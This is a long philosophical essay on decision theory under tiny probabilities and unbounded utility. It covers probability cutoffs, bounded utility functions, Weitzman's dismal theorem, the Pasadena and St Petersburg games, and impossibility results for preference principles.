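| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single group with a probability of 2 percent, which is just enough to count. She prefers A, which is worth 20, to B, which is worth 10. When she compares B with C, the number 1 forms its own group with a probability of 1 percent. She ignores it and prefers B, which then pays 10, to C, which pays 1. When she compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 form separate groups of 1 percent each. She ignores both and prefers C, which then pays 1, to A, which pays nothing. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

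She could instead form the groups once for the whole menu. With all three options available, she would ignore the numbers 1 and 2 and choose B. But if someone withdrew C, which she was not going to choose, she would switch to A.

Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, including the tail rule, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to cyclic preferences. Cibinel also argues that letting the cutoff vary with the context does not help, which is a problem for Smith, whose ε can differ between lotteries. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) sets out a wider conflict between caution about long shots and transitive preferences, and Cibinel's dilemma is one part of it.

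### Risks that add up

Suppose a plant manager can skip a safety check before each run of a machine. Skipping it saves 0.01 and carries a 1-in-2-million chance of destroying the plant. If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she skips the check every time. After a million runs she has saved 10,000, and the chance that she has destroyed the plant is 39 percent. After five million runs it is 92 percent.

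Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection to Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency principle Smith also accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith replied the same year that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and Monton later agreed. On this view, the manager is choosing a policy for a million runs, and she should keep the checks because a 39 percent risk is far above any cutoff.

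The reply works for the plant, where one person makes all the choices and can foresee them, but it is less convincing when different people make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. With five million systems, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent, but no system is used if every operator ignores her own small chance.

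If the choices are evaluated together, all the operators should act. By this method, an operator with the only such system in the world should do nothing, although her chance of success and her costs are the same as theirs. What an operator should do then depends on how many distant strangers face a similar choice, even though she cannot influence them and their success does not depend on hers.

A single act can also spread a risk over many people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is below the cutoff, so the shot counts as an improvement for each of them, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

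### Mixing gambles

The tail rule and the capping rule avoid the dominance failures above, but they violate independence. Kosonen compares receiving nothing with a coin toss that yields either 1 or −1,000,000. Both rules rank receiving nothing above the coin toss. Now suppose each option has only a 2 percent chance of taking effect, and the agent otherwise receives 1.

| Probability | 98% | 1% | 1% | Value after the cutoff |
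|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Mixture with the coin toss | 1 | 1 | −1,000,000 | 0.99 |

These values come from the capping rule with a cutoff of 2 percent. The huge loss has a probability of only 1 percent, so the rule ignores it, however large it is, and ranks the mixture with the coin toss higher. The tail rule gives the same ranking with a cutoff of 1 percent.

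An exploiter can take advantage of this reversal. Suppose the agent holds the mixture with the coin toss and knows that, if the 2 percent chance comes up, she may exchange the toss for nothing before the coin lands. She foresees that she would make the exchange, which would leave her with the mixture she now finds less attractive. She therefore pays a small fee, say 0.005, to give up the right to exchange. She could have kept the same mixture for free by declining the exchange.

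Kosonen notes that evaluating similar choices together does not help here, since the two decisions are not similar. The agent could escape by resolving in advance to decline the exchange. But if the 2 percent chance came up, she would have to accept an even chance of losing 1,000,000 when she could lose nothing. Kosonen considers that untenable, and it seems an odd result for a theory designed to prevent reckless choices.

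### Weights, knowledge and estimation errors

Lara Buchak's 2013 theory reduces the weight of small probabilities gradually. One weighting she discusses squares the probability, so a 1-in-8 chance of gaining 8 units adds one eighth of a unit instead of one. This makes the value of the ordinary St Petersburg game finite, but prizes of 4ⁿ make it infinite again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Buchak's theory also needs a cutoff.

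Another proposal is to ignore outcomes that we know will not happen, instead of those below a numerical cutoff. If Pascal knows that the mugger will not deliver, he can leave the reward out of his calculation. Kosonen objects that people can lose knowledge as evidence arrives. Someone may know that her lottery ticket will not match all seven numbers, then learn that it has matched five and no longer know this. She can foresee that she would then trade a ticket that pays for five matches for one that pays only for seven, and she would pay now to prevent the trade, which is the same kind of exploitation as before.

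Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes the probabilities within a model of the world from a person's confidence in the model. At a well-regulated casino, the chance that a roulette wheel stops on 12 is 1 in 38. At an unfamiliar one, the gambler must also consider whether the wheel is fair. A cutoff based on doubts about our estimates can therefore apply to the mugger's magical powers, but it gives no reason to ignore the twentieth toss of a coin that we know to be fair.

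Russell examines what happens if Pascal corrects for his errors without ignoring any outcomes. People can easily misjudge a tiny probability by several orders of magnitude, and overestimating it tenfold inflates an expected value by more than underestimating it tenfold reduces it. In one of Russell's models, the true probability is probably near 10⁻¹⁶ and the typical error is three orders of magnitude. If Pascal then estimates the mugger's honesty at 10⁻¹², he should divide that estimate by 225. He should refuse an offer that seems worth 100 times its cost but accept one that seems worth 1,000 times as much as it costs. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ is probably too low, so he should revise it upwards and be more willing to deal with a mugger who looks especially dishonest. The correction is always a finite factor, so the mugger can still overcome it by promising enough.

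## Putting a ceiling and a floor on utility

Pascal's mugger can overcome any small probability by promising more, but only if there is no limit to what a promise can be worth. Suppose no outcome is worth more than a trillion wallets to Pascal. If he puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the best possible offer is worth a ten-thousandth of a wallet, so he can refuse without ignoring any outcome.

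Many economists hold that rational utility has a ceiling and a floor. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility. If all utilities lie between −50 and 100, for example, the probability-weighted gains total at most 100 and the probability-weighted losses at most 50, so their sum is the same in any order. On this view, gambles such as the Pasadena game need no special rule.

Karl Menger thought that a ceiling on utility was the only way to resolve the St Petersburg paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1970 that we should assume utility is bounded because we need that assumption to avoid the paradox. This reason won't persuade anyone who accepts the infinite valuation, as Hájek and Nover do. In 1977 the economist Robert Aumann offered an independent reason for bounding utility.

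### A long and happy life against a long shot

Aumann's argument concerns a person who can be sure of a long and happy life. Sprenger and Heesen explain that if utility has no ceiling, she should trade that life for a gamble with a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better, in which she otherwise loses everything she values. If losing everything has a utility of 0 and the long and happy life has a utility of 1, then without a ceiling some outcome has a utility above 10¹⁰⁰, and a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of it is worth more than 1. Aumann thought that no rational person would make this trade.

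The gamble has only two outcomes and a finite expectation, so it is also the better choice under weak expected value and the other extensions of the standard theory. A ceiling on utility rules it out, because if the best possible outcome is worth 1,000 long and happy lives, no prize justifies staking one such life on a chance below 1 in 1,000.

Someone who accepts unbounded utility can reply that nobody can imagine an outcome 10¹⁰⁰ times as good as a happy life, so our reluctance may reflect a failure of imagination. Lehmann gives a different reply in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, finding Aumann convincing about unbounded utilities but not about infinite ones. If a long and happy life itself has infinite utility and nothing is better, there is no better prize to trade it for. On this view, a patient with a few weeks to live would have to prefer an operation that brings either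 a long life or immediate death, however small its chance of success. Lehmann holds only that such a preference is not irrational.

### Why falling returns are not enough

Limits on what money can buy do not show that utility has a ceiling. Aumann noted that the prizes in a lottery could be experiences, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a person with all the wealth she can use may still want her friends, and then strangers, to be equally fortunate.

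Utility can grow without limit even if each extra coin adds less of it, as Menger's point about raising the prizes shows. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, the ordinary St Petersburg game is worth only 4 coins, but the same edition describes a game with prizes large enough to make the expected utility infinite.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
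| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Prize | 100 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10 to the power 2ⁿ |
| Utility (logarithm to base 10) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |
| Probability × utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### One bounded function and two scales

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/c),

where x is the payoff in coins and c sets how quickly utility approaches its maximum of 1. With c at 100, a payoff of 10 has a utility of 0.095, a payoff of 100 has 0.632 and a payoff of 1,000 has 0.99995. More coins are always better, but the improvement soon becomes tiny.

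For the St Petersburg game with c at 100, the terms of the expected utility, each multiplied by 100, are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.86, 0.74, 0.56, 0.36 and so on. Without the ceiling, each would be 1. With the ceiling, the terms add up to 6.76, so the expected utility is 0.0676. A sure payoff of −100 × ln(1 − 0.0676), or about 7 coins, has the same utility. The next table gives the equivalent sure payoff for three versions of the game.

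| Prize for heads on toss n | c = 100 | c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| 4ⁿ | 26.9 | 2,558 |
| 10 to the power 2ⁿ | 169 | 291,000 |

The value of the ordinary game depends only weakly on c, rising by about 10 coins whenever c grows a thousandfold. If the game stops without a prize after toss 100, it is still worth 20.0 at the higher scale, compared with a standard expected value of 100. The other two games depend on c far more. With prizes of 4ⁿ, the value grows roughly as the square root of c, and with the fastest-growing prizes it is about 1,700 times as high in the second column as in the first.

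So we can infer little about where the ceiling is from a low price for the ordinary game. The earlier encyclopedia entry uses a harder ceiling, under which utility equals money up to a limit and then stops rising. The game is worth 7.56 with a limit of 100 and about 25 with a limit of 16 million. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay 25 to play.

Games with losses also need a floor. The function above falls without limit for negative x, so it would give the Pasadena game an expected utility of minus infinity. We can instead give a gain of x a utility of a(1 − e^(−x/a)) and a loss of x a utility of −b(1 − e^(−x/b)), which makes a the ceiling and −b the floor. When a and b are both 100, Pasadena is worth 0.69, close to its weak expected value. When a is 10,000 and b is 100, it is worth 0.98, and with those values swapped it is worth 0.40. Altadena is better than Pasadena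 in every case, because utility always rises with the payoff. But the value of either game depends on where we set the ceiling and the floor, much as it depended on the cutoffs for gains and losses.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A missing floor produces a well-known result in climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. In his model, utility is C^(1−η)/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a value he considers plausible, utility is −1/C, which has a ceiling of 0 but falls without limit as C approaches zero.

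Weitzman asks how much people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. The amount is proportional to the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is the expected value of 1/C² when η is 2. If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, this expectation is finite. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.

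Suppose consumption falls to e^(−y), so its marginal utility is e^(2y), and suppose the probability density shrinks as y⁻²⁰. The product of the two is about 5 × 10⁻¹² at y = 10 and about 3 billion at y = 50. It keeps growing after that, so expected marginal utility is infinite. With more observations, the density shrinks as a higher power of y, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Weitzman calls his general version of this result the dismal theorem.

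In this example, the product starts to rise only when consumption falls to about 1/22,000 of today's level. The infinity therefore comes from levels of consumption on which nobody could live. Weitzman removes it by introducing a consumption level D at which people die and setting utility to 0 at and below D. Above D, utility is 1/D − 1/C.

He chooses D using the rate λ at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, which he puts at very roughly 100 times a person's consumption. When η is 2, D equals 1/(1 + λ), and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). The results for a probability of 0.5 percent are as follows.

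| λ | Lowest survivable consumption D | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

Weitzman himself gives the 83 percent figure. He thinks values of λ well above 100 are appropriate when all of civilisation is at stake, but he has no reliable way of choosing one. He concedes that a bound on utility makes the expectation finite, but objects that the answer may then be very large and depend on a number that nobody understands well.

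Evidence can reduce this dependence, because for any fixed D, enough observations make consumption near D so improbable that the exact level of D hardly matters. But a low enough D still dominates the result for any fixed set of observations. Weitzman thinks we know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to be close to the case where D hardly matters, but that climate change is closer to the case where it dominates. He also lists pandemics and runaway computer systems among the few other risks to which the theorem might apply.

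### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, published the main reply. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he stressed that these conditions restrict people's preferences as well as the structure of the uncertainty. In a 2010 version of that article, he agreed that improbable disasters are sometimes extremely important, but concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date".

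Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's utility function can produce extreme results. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in all his own models, so if it is unreliable for disasters, the moderate policies those models recommend are also in doubt. Nordhaus also questioned how Weitzman had combined 22 studies of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Weitzman replied that even if this objection reduced the chance of warming above 6.4°C from 5 percent to 2 percent, he would still find the number disturbing.

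Nordhaus seems right that the infinity has little force, since it requires utility to keep falling after everyone would be dead. But this reply doesn't resolve Weitzman's concern about the finite answer. With a floor on utility, a society might still rationally give up a third of its consumption or nearly all of it, depending on where the floor is.

### Where the ceiling lies

Critics of bounded utility object that any particular ceiling looks arbitrary. A hard limit of 100 coins would make a person indifferent between winning 100 coins and winning 10,000. Raising the limit to 16 million gives a more acceptable price for the St Petersburg game, but that isn't evidence that utility stops there. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that adopting a ceiling to avoid giving the game infinite value is ad hoc.

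A proof that rationality requires a ceiling would answer this charge. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational preference imply one. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, presents alternative axioms that allow unbounded utility and exclude games such as alternating St Petersburg. The current encyclopedia entry appeals to continuity, the axiom that Ord's infinite values violate. Continuity excludes infinitely valuable prizes, but it still allows finite prizes with no upper limit on their value.

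Sprenger and Heesen accept that both the bound and the price of a single Pasadena game vary from person to person. They prove that these differences vanish for the average of many plays. They also consider the objection that a bound trivialises the puzzle because Nover and Hájek stated its payoffs directly in utility. They reply that it is doubtful whether anyone can speak consistently about rational choice when payoffs in utility have no limit.

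Aumann's example suggests a way to locate a person's ceiling. We can ask her how small a chance of the best outcome she can conceive would still be enough for her to risk a long and happy life. If her answer is 1 in 1,000, that outcome is worth 1,000 such lives to her. This makes the ceiling no more arbitrary than her other preferences, though it gives no guidance when people with different ceilings must choose a policy together.

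### Billions of lives near the ceiling

The harder objection concerns outcomes whose utility is already close to the maximum. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, a world with more happy people, or more planets full of them, always seems better, so utility can never reach a finite level at which nothing more adds value. But as Sprenger and Heesen point out for money, utility can be bounded without there being such a level, because it can keep rising toward its ceiling without ever reaching it.

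The extra value can still become extremely small. Suppose the utility of a world with x happy lives is 1 − e^(−x/c), where c is 10 billion. Adding 10 billion lives to an empty world raises utility by 0.63. Adding them to a world that already has 200 billion raises it by about 1.3 billionths, which is 485 million times less, although the new lives are just as good for the people who live them. A floor has the same effect on harms, so one more disaster barely lowers utility if things are already bad enough.

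Defenders can reply that utility in this sense measures which risks are worth taking, not how much each life matters. The larger population is still better. The function implies only that, when 200 billion happy lives are already secure, nobody should accept more than about a 1-in-770-million risk of losing them all to add another 10 billion. That much caution may seem sensible when a whole civilisation is at stake. It is harder to defend if the 200 billion people live far away and none of our choices affect them, because their existence still reduces the value of helping people here.

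A higher ceiling postpones this problem but makes tiny chances of enormous payoffs valuable again. If c is 10⁵⁰ lives, no realistic population comes near the ceiling, so 10 billion lives count for almost as much in a crowded world as in an empty one. But a 1-in-10⁴⁰ chance of creating 10⁵⁰ happy lives is then worth as much as creating more than 6 billion for certain.

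## Whether a long run of plays settles the value of one play

Over a long series of Pasadena games, a player will probably gain money if each ticket costs less than ln 2 (about 0.69) and probably lose money if it costs more. Someone who buys a single ticket, however, has the same chance of losing money at 0.65 as at 0.75. The smallest positive payoff is 2, so at any price between 0 and 2 she comes out ahead exactly when the first heads falls on an odd toss, which has a probability of two thirds. Treating ln 2 as the right price for one ticket therefore requires a reason to apply the long-run result to a single play.

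Sprenger and Heesen spell out the reasoning behind the tentative proposal in Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations*. The plays are independent and indistinguishable, so if ln 2 is the right price for the average of many plays, this must be because of properties that each play has on its own. The inference assumes both that the averaged game is worth ln 2 and that a single play is worth the same as the average.

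Hájek and Nover discussed the proposal in *Complex Expectations* but, according to Sprenger and Heesen, did not reach a final verdict. Hájek and Nover called for new axioms, and weak expectations alone do not supply one. The weak law of large numbers is a theorem about how averages behave. It implies nothing about what anyone should prefer without a premise linking averages to preferences, and that premise would itself be a new axiom.

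### A price that only an enormous series could justify

Alexander uses his modified Pasadena game to argue against inferring the value of a single play from a long run of plays. He concludes that nobody should price individual plays by the weak expectation without considering further information.

A modified Pasadena game, which is not Alexander's own example, shows how far the weak expectation can be from anything a player is likely to receive. In this version, every loss from toss 102 to toss 1,000,000 becomes a gain of the same size. Changing the loss at toss n adds 2/n to the truncated expectation. Together the changes add 9.20, so the weak expected value rises from 0.69 to 9.89.

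The two games pay different amounts only if the first 101 tosses all land tails, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰. A person who pays 9 for one ticket to the modified game has a 99 percent chance of losing money. She would have to play more than 10 to the power 100,000 games before she was likely to be ahead. The long-run argument still supports buying the ticket, because it requires only that she would probably be ahead after some number of plays, however large.

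The standard theory gives much the same advice, so the example supports Alexander less strongly than it seems to. The changes affect only finitely many payoffs, so independence and the ordinary rule for gambles with finitely many outcomes already imply that the modified game is exactly as good as a Pasadena game in which heads on the first toss pays 20.40 instead of 2. A half chance of an extra 18.40 is worth 9.20, the same as the changes. Anyone who would pay 9 for that more attractive ticket should therefore pay 9 for the other one too. The price of 9.89 is no stranger than other prices for long shots based on expected value. The example does undermine the idea that long-run results explain the price, since nobody could ever play enough games to see them.

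### Which unlikely results to ignore

Sprenger and Heesen object that the averaged game has no definite value either. By the weak law, the average of enough plays lies close to ln 2 with probability at least 1 − ε, however small ε is. This is a reason to value the average at ln 2 only if we may ignore what happens in the remaining cases. Ignoring them seems reasonable at first, since people ignore small risks when they cross a street or board an aeroplane.

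But the average of N plays is itself a gamble without a standard expected value, because a single enormous prize or loss can move it arbitrarily far up or down. Suppose we pick a level that the average has a chance of less than ε of falling below, and count all results below that level as zero. This limits the losses but not the gains, so the averaged game now has an infinite expected value. If we ignore the highest results instead, its expected value is negative infinity.

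The arithmetic is simplest for a single play, where the same thing happens.

| Outcomes counted as zero | Their total probability | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Losses after toss 20 | 1 in 3.1 million | ∞ |
| Gains after toss 21 | 1 in 6.3 million | −∞ |
| Losses after toss 20, gains after toss 21 | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.72 |
| Losses after toss 20, gains after toss 115,681 | 1 in 3.1 million | 5.00 |

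With an ordinary gamble, it hardly matters which improbable results we ignore. If a ticket pays 10 or nothing, ignoring results with a total probability of one in a million cannot change its value by more than 0.00001. Sprenger and Heesen conclude that the Pasadena game has no privileged set of negligible outcomes, just as Nover and Hájek found no privileged order for adding its terms. They also consider the reply that the average is probably close to ln 2 at every larger number of plays, not just at one particular number. This does not help, because the same choice about what to ignore arises at each number.

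### Cutting both ends evenly

A defender of weak expected value can reply that one-sided cuts are biased, and that we should discount very high and very low results evenly. Sprenger and Heesen object that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. They have a point, because the weak law implies that results far from ln 2 are improbable, but not that someone who ignores the low ones must also ignore the high ones.

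The reply doesn't require the two sides to be cut equally, though. Suppose we ignore the highest payoffs of a Pasadena game up to a total probability of ε, and the lowest up to a total probability of kε. Multiplying a small probability by k moves the cut by about log₂ k tosses, and each toss near the nth contributes only about 1/n to the total. As ε shrinks, both cuts move to later tosses, so the effect of k disappears. The value approaches ln 2 whether k is 1, 1,000 or one millionth. The answer can differ only if we leave one side intact or let the imbalance grow without limit.

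Ruling out such lopsided cuts still requires a premise with independent support. Lauwers and Vallentyne offer support from another version of their endless life, which involves no chance. The days are worth −1 each up to some date and 2 each afterwards. The total goes to minus infinity if we add three earlier days for every later one, but to plus infinity if we extend the period equally in both directions. They hold that this life has infinite positive value and use the case to motivate equal expansion, though they concede that this valuation is highly controversial.

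So requiring gains and losses to be cut evenly need not beg the question. But a defender who relies on this requirement gives up most of what the long run was supposed to provide, because we can make the same cuts in a single play and reach ln 2, as the principal value does, without imagining any other plays.

### How slowly the unlikely results disappear

In the Pasadena game, the ignored cases remain fairly likely even after a very large number of plays. The dispute over what to ignore would matter less if they soon became too improbable to worry about.

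A single payoff shifts the average over N plays by more than 1 if its size exceeds N. In a million plays, only a game of at least 25 tosses can do this, because the payoff is about 699,000 in size on toss 24 and about 1.34 million on toss 25. A game lasts that long if its first 24 tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁴ (about 1 in 17 million). A million plays include 0.060 such games on average, and the chance of at least one is 5.8 percent.

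| Plays | First toss with a large enough payoff | Chance per play | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 14 | 1 in 8,192 | 11.5% |
| One million | 25 | 1 in 17 million | 5.8% |
| One billion | 36 | 1 in 34 billion | 2.9% |
| One trillion | 46 | 1 in 35 trillion | 2.8% |

The chance falls unevenly because the payoffs roughly double from one toss to the next. The smallest payoff above a billion is 1.91 billion, while the smallest above a trillion is only 1.53 trillion. This difference offsets most of the improvement from the extra plays.

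At one game per second, day and night, a billion plays would take about 32 years. Even then, there would be a 3 percent chance that a single game had moved the average by more than the price of a ticket. Few people would ignore that risk, especially when the loss has no limit. For the ticket that pays 10 or nothing, by contrast, the chance that the average of a million plays is off by 0.05 or more is less than 1 in 10²². The comparison with ordinary gambles made the long-run argument attractive, but it is much weaker for any series of plays that a person could complete.

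### When the long run does fix a price

Sprenger and Heesen do find a role for weak expectations, provided that utility is bounded above and below. Suppose each person in a group has a bounded, continuous utility function that always rises with money, and prices a gamble at the sure sum whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. Sprenger and Heesen prove that as N grows, everyone's price for the average payoff of N plays approaches the gamble's weak expected value, however much their utility functions differ.

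The proof splits the results into two groups. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the average is so close to ln 2 that its utility differs from the utility of ln 2 by no more than a small amount δ. In the remaining cases, the difference is at most 2C, where C is a bound on the size of anyone's utility. The expected utility of the average therefore differs from the utility of ln 2 by at most

(1 − ε)δ + 2εC.

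With enough plays, we can make δ and ε as small as we like, so both terms shrink to zero and the prices converge to ln 2. Ignoring improbable results is harmless here, whether they are gains or losses, because utility is bounded. Without a bound, there would be no finite C, and results with a tiny probability ε could still contribute an unlimited gain or loss.

People's prices converge slowly as the number of plays grows, though. Under the exponential utility function, a person with a ceiling of 10,000 and a floor of −100 values one Pasadena game at 0.98, while a person with a ceiling of 100 and a floor of −10,000 values it at 0.40. They still value the average of a million games at about 0.8 and 0.6, respectively.

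The theorem also concerns the average payoff, not the total. Someone who plays a million games at full stakes receives the total, and Sprenger and Heesen note that people need not agree on its price, because bounded utility does not rise in proportion to money. To receive the average, she would have to play each game for a millionth of the usual stakes. A million people could also each receive the average by playing one game each and sharing the results equally. The members of a large enough pool should accept a price near ln 2 for a share, even if they would disagree about the price of playing alone.

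Sprenger and Heesen regard that disagreement as perfectly rational. The price of a single game depends heavily on how someone assesses very large gains and losses, because there are no other plays to average them out. One play can therefore differ in value from the average of many, even though the plays are all alike, and Easwaran's inference requires the two values to be equal. A person with bounded utility doesn't need the inference anyway, because one Pasadena game already has a finite expected utility for her.

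### Choices that come only once

Vallentyne and Lauwers take nearly the opposite view and base every assessment of value on long-run averages. They give some motivation for this framework but do not claim to have proved it.

Their view does not require anyone to repeat a choice, because Feller's test for a weak expected value uses only the payoffs and probabilities of one play. A gamble offered only once therefore has the same weak value as one offered every day. This answers the objection that an unrepeatable gamble has no long run, but someone could accept that a billion imaginary plays would probably average out and still see no reason why results she will never receive should determine what she pays for one play.

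For ordinary decisions, she has a practical reason to care about averages. Over a lifetime she will face many different risks, and independent risks can offset one another much as repeated plays do. But this works only if no single risk is too large compared with the rest. If one decision puts more at stake than all her others combined, good luck elsewhere cannot make up for a bad result, and she would want guidance most for a choice of that kind.

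If she gives up long-run reasoning without replacing it, however, she has very little to guide her choice. Stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* defends as a rule for single choices, does not rank a Pasadena ticket against any sure amount. Applied to the game in isolation, the rule would allow her to pay a million for one ticket, or to turn down a ticket that came with a million in cash.

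She can instead use Goodsell's symmetry and continuity axioms to defend a price of ln 2 for a play that will never be repeated. The axioms yield the same number from the payoffs and probabilities alone. Her case for the price is then only as strong as her case for the axioms, and more plays would not strengthen it.

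## Which principles of preference have to go

Some principles that support expected value for ordinary gambles conflict with each other when utility has no limit. A player deciding whether to switch tickets can face this conflict.

Suppose she learns that her St Petersburg ticket has won 16. She values a fresh ticket more than any finite prize, so she would swap the 16 for a fresh ticket. She would do the same if she had won 1,024 or a billion. She knows before looking that she will want to swap, so it seems she might as well swap now.

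The argument for swapping one St Petersburg ticket for another also supports swapping a ticket for a worse one. A ticket with only a half chance of being valid still has an infinite expectation, so she would swap any finite prize for it. Since a valid ticket always pays a finite prize, by the same reasoning she should give it up, before seeing what it pays, for a ticket with a half chance of being valid. This violates stochastic dominance, because the second ticket is less likely to exceed any given level of winnings.

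### Reasoning through infinitely many cases

The argument moves from "she would swap whatever she learned" to "she should swap now". When there are finitely many cases, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle allows this step. It says that if one option is at least as good as another in every case, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better in some case with positive probability. The countable sure-thing principle extends this to an infinite list of cases, each with positive probability.

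The extended principle leads to a contradiction when two St Petersburg tickets depend on separate coins. Given any result for one ticket, the other is better, because a ticket whose result is still unknown is worth more than any finite prize. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other.

Goodsell (2023, *Unbounded Utility*) reaches a similar contradiction without comparing an infinitely valuable ticket with a finite prize. His example amounts to comparing the gambles Z and X₁ of Seidenfeld and colleagues. Z pays 2ⁿ when the first heads comes on toss n, while X₁ pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if an extra coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. If n is 3, Z pays 8 and X₁ is an even chance of 16 or 2, which is worth 9. X₁ is worth one unit more than Z whatever n is, so the countable sure-thing principle ranks it higher, even though the two gambles give the same chance of every payoff.

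Vallentyne and Lauwers would deny that equal chances make these gambles equally good. Goodsell shows that denying this does not save the principle. He adds a third ticket, Y, which depends on a separate series of tosses, and divides the states by the length of the longer series. If the longer series takes three tosses, Z and Y each have a 7/13 chance of paying 8, a 2/13 chance of paying 4 and a 4/13 chance of paying 2. They are equally good in this case if equal chances make gambles with finitely many payoffs equally good. The same holds for every other length, so under the countable sure-thing principle Z and Y are equally good overall. A parallel argument makes X₁ and Y equally good. But X₁ is better than Z, so transitivity fails.

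### Four conditions that cannot all hold

A related proof uses neither expected values nor the assumption that every pair of gambles has a ranking. It shows that four conditions are inconsistent:

- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless list of outcomes, each better than the last, and each no better than an even chance of the next one or a fixed baseline.
- Intermediate mixtures: if B is better than A, any mixture that gives each a positive chance is better than A and worse than B.
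- Very weak dominance: replacing the parts of a mixture with gambles at least as good never makes the mixture worse, even if there are infinitely many parts.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Let the baseline be 0 and the outcomes be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The proof compares two gambles, G and H.

| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
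|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in G | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | 16/243 |
| Probability in H | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | 64/729 |

G is a three-quarters chance of H and a one-quarter chance of 0. H is better than 0, so by intermediate mixtures H is better than G.

Very weak dominance gives the opposite result. We first replace every payoff of 1 in G with 0, which does not improve G and raises the chance of 0 to 5/9. We then pair the 4/27 chance of 2 with an equal chance of 0, which makes an 8/27 chance of an even gamble between 0 and 2. A sure 1 is no better than that gamble, so we can replace the gamble with 1. In the same way, we replace the 8/81 chance of 4 and an equal chance of 0 with a 16/81 chance of 2. Continuing through all the payoffs reduces the chance of 0 from 5/9 to 1/9 and turns G into H. No step improves the gamble, so G is at least as good as H.

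One response is to treat all gambles with an infinite expectation as equally good. This violates the principle of intermediate mixtures, because a 50% chance of getting a St Petersburg ticket then has the same value as the ticket itself. It also doesn't help when both gains and losses are unbounded, as the following gamble shows.

| Payoff | 1 | −2 | 7 | −14 | 31 | −62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
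| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |

Suppose we group each gain with the loss after it. The first payoff in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so 1 and −2 together are worth 0, as are 7 and −14, and 31 and −62. The whole gamble is a mixture of parts worth 0, so it should be no better than 0. We can also leave the first 1 on its own and group each loss with the gain after it. Then −2 and 7 together are worth 1, as are −14 and 31. The same gamble is now a mixture of parts worth 1, so it should be at least as good as 1. This argument needs only transitivity and the assumption that if every part of a mixture is at least as good as some outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise if every part is no better.

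### Dominated plans and unwelcome information

Very weak dominance is part of a stronger principle that Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call countable independence, which adds that the mixture improves if any replacement with a positive probability is an improvement. The St Petersburg game violates this stronger principle. The game is a mixture of its prizes, each of which is worse than the game, so replacing every prize with another play of the game should improve the mixture. But a mixture of only St Petersburg games is itself the St Petersburg game, so the game would have to be better than itself.

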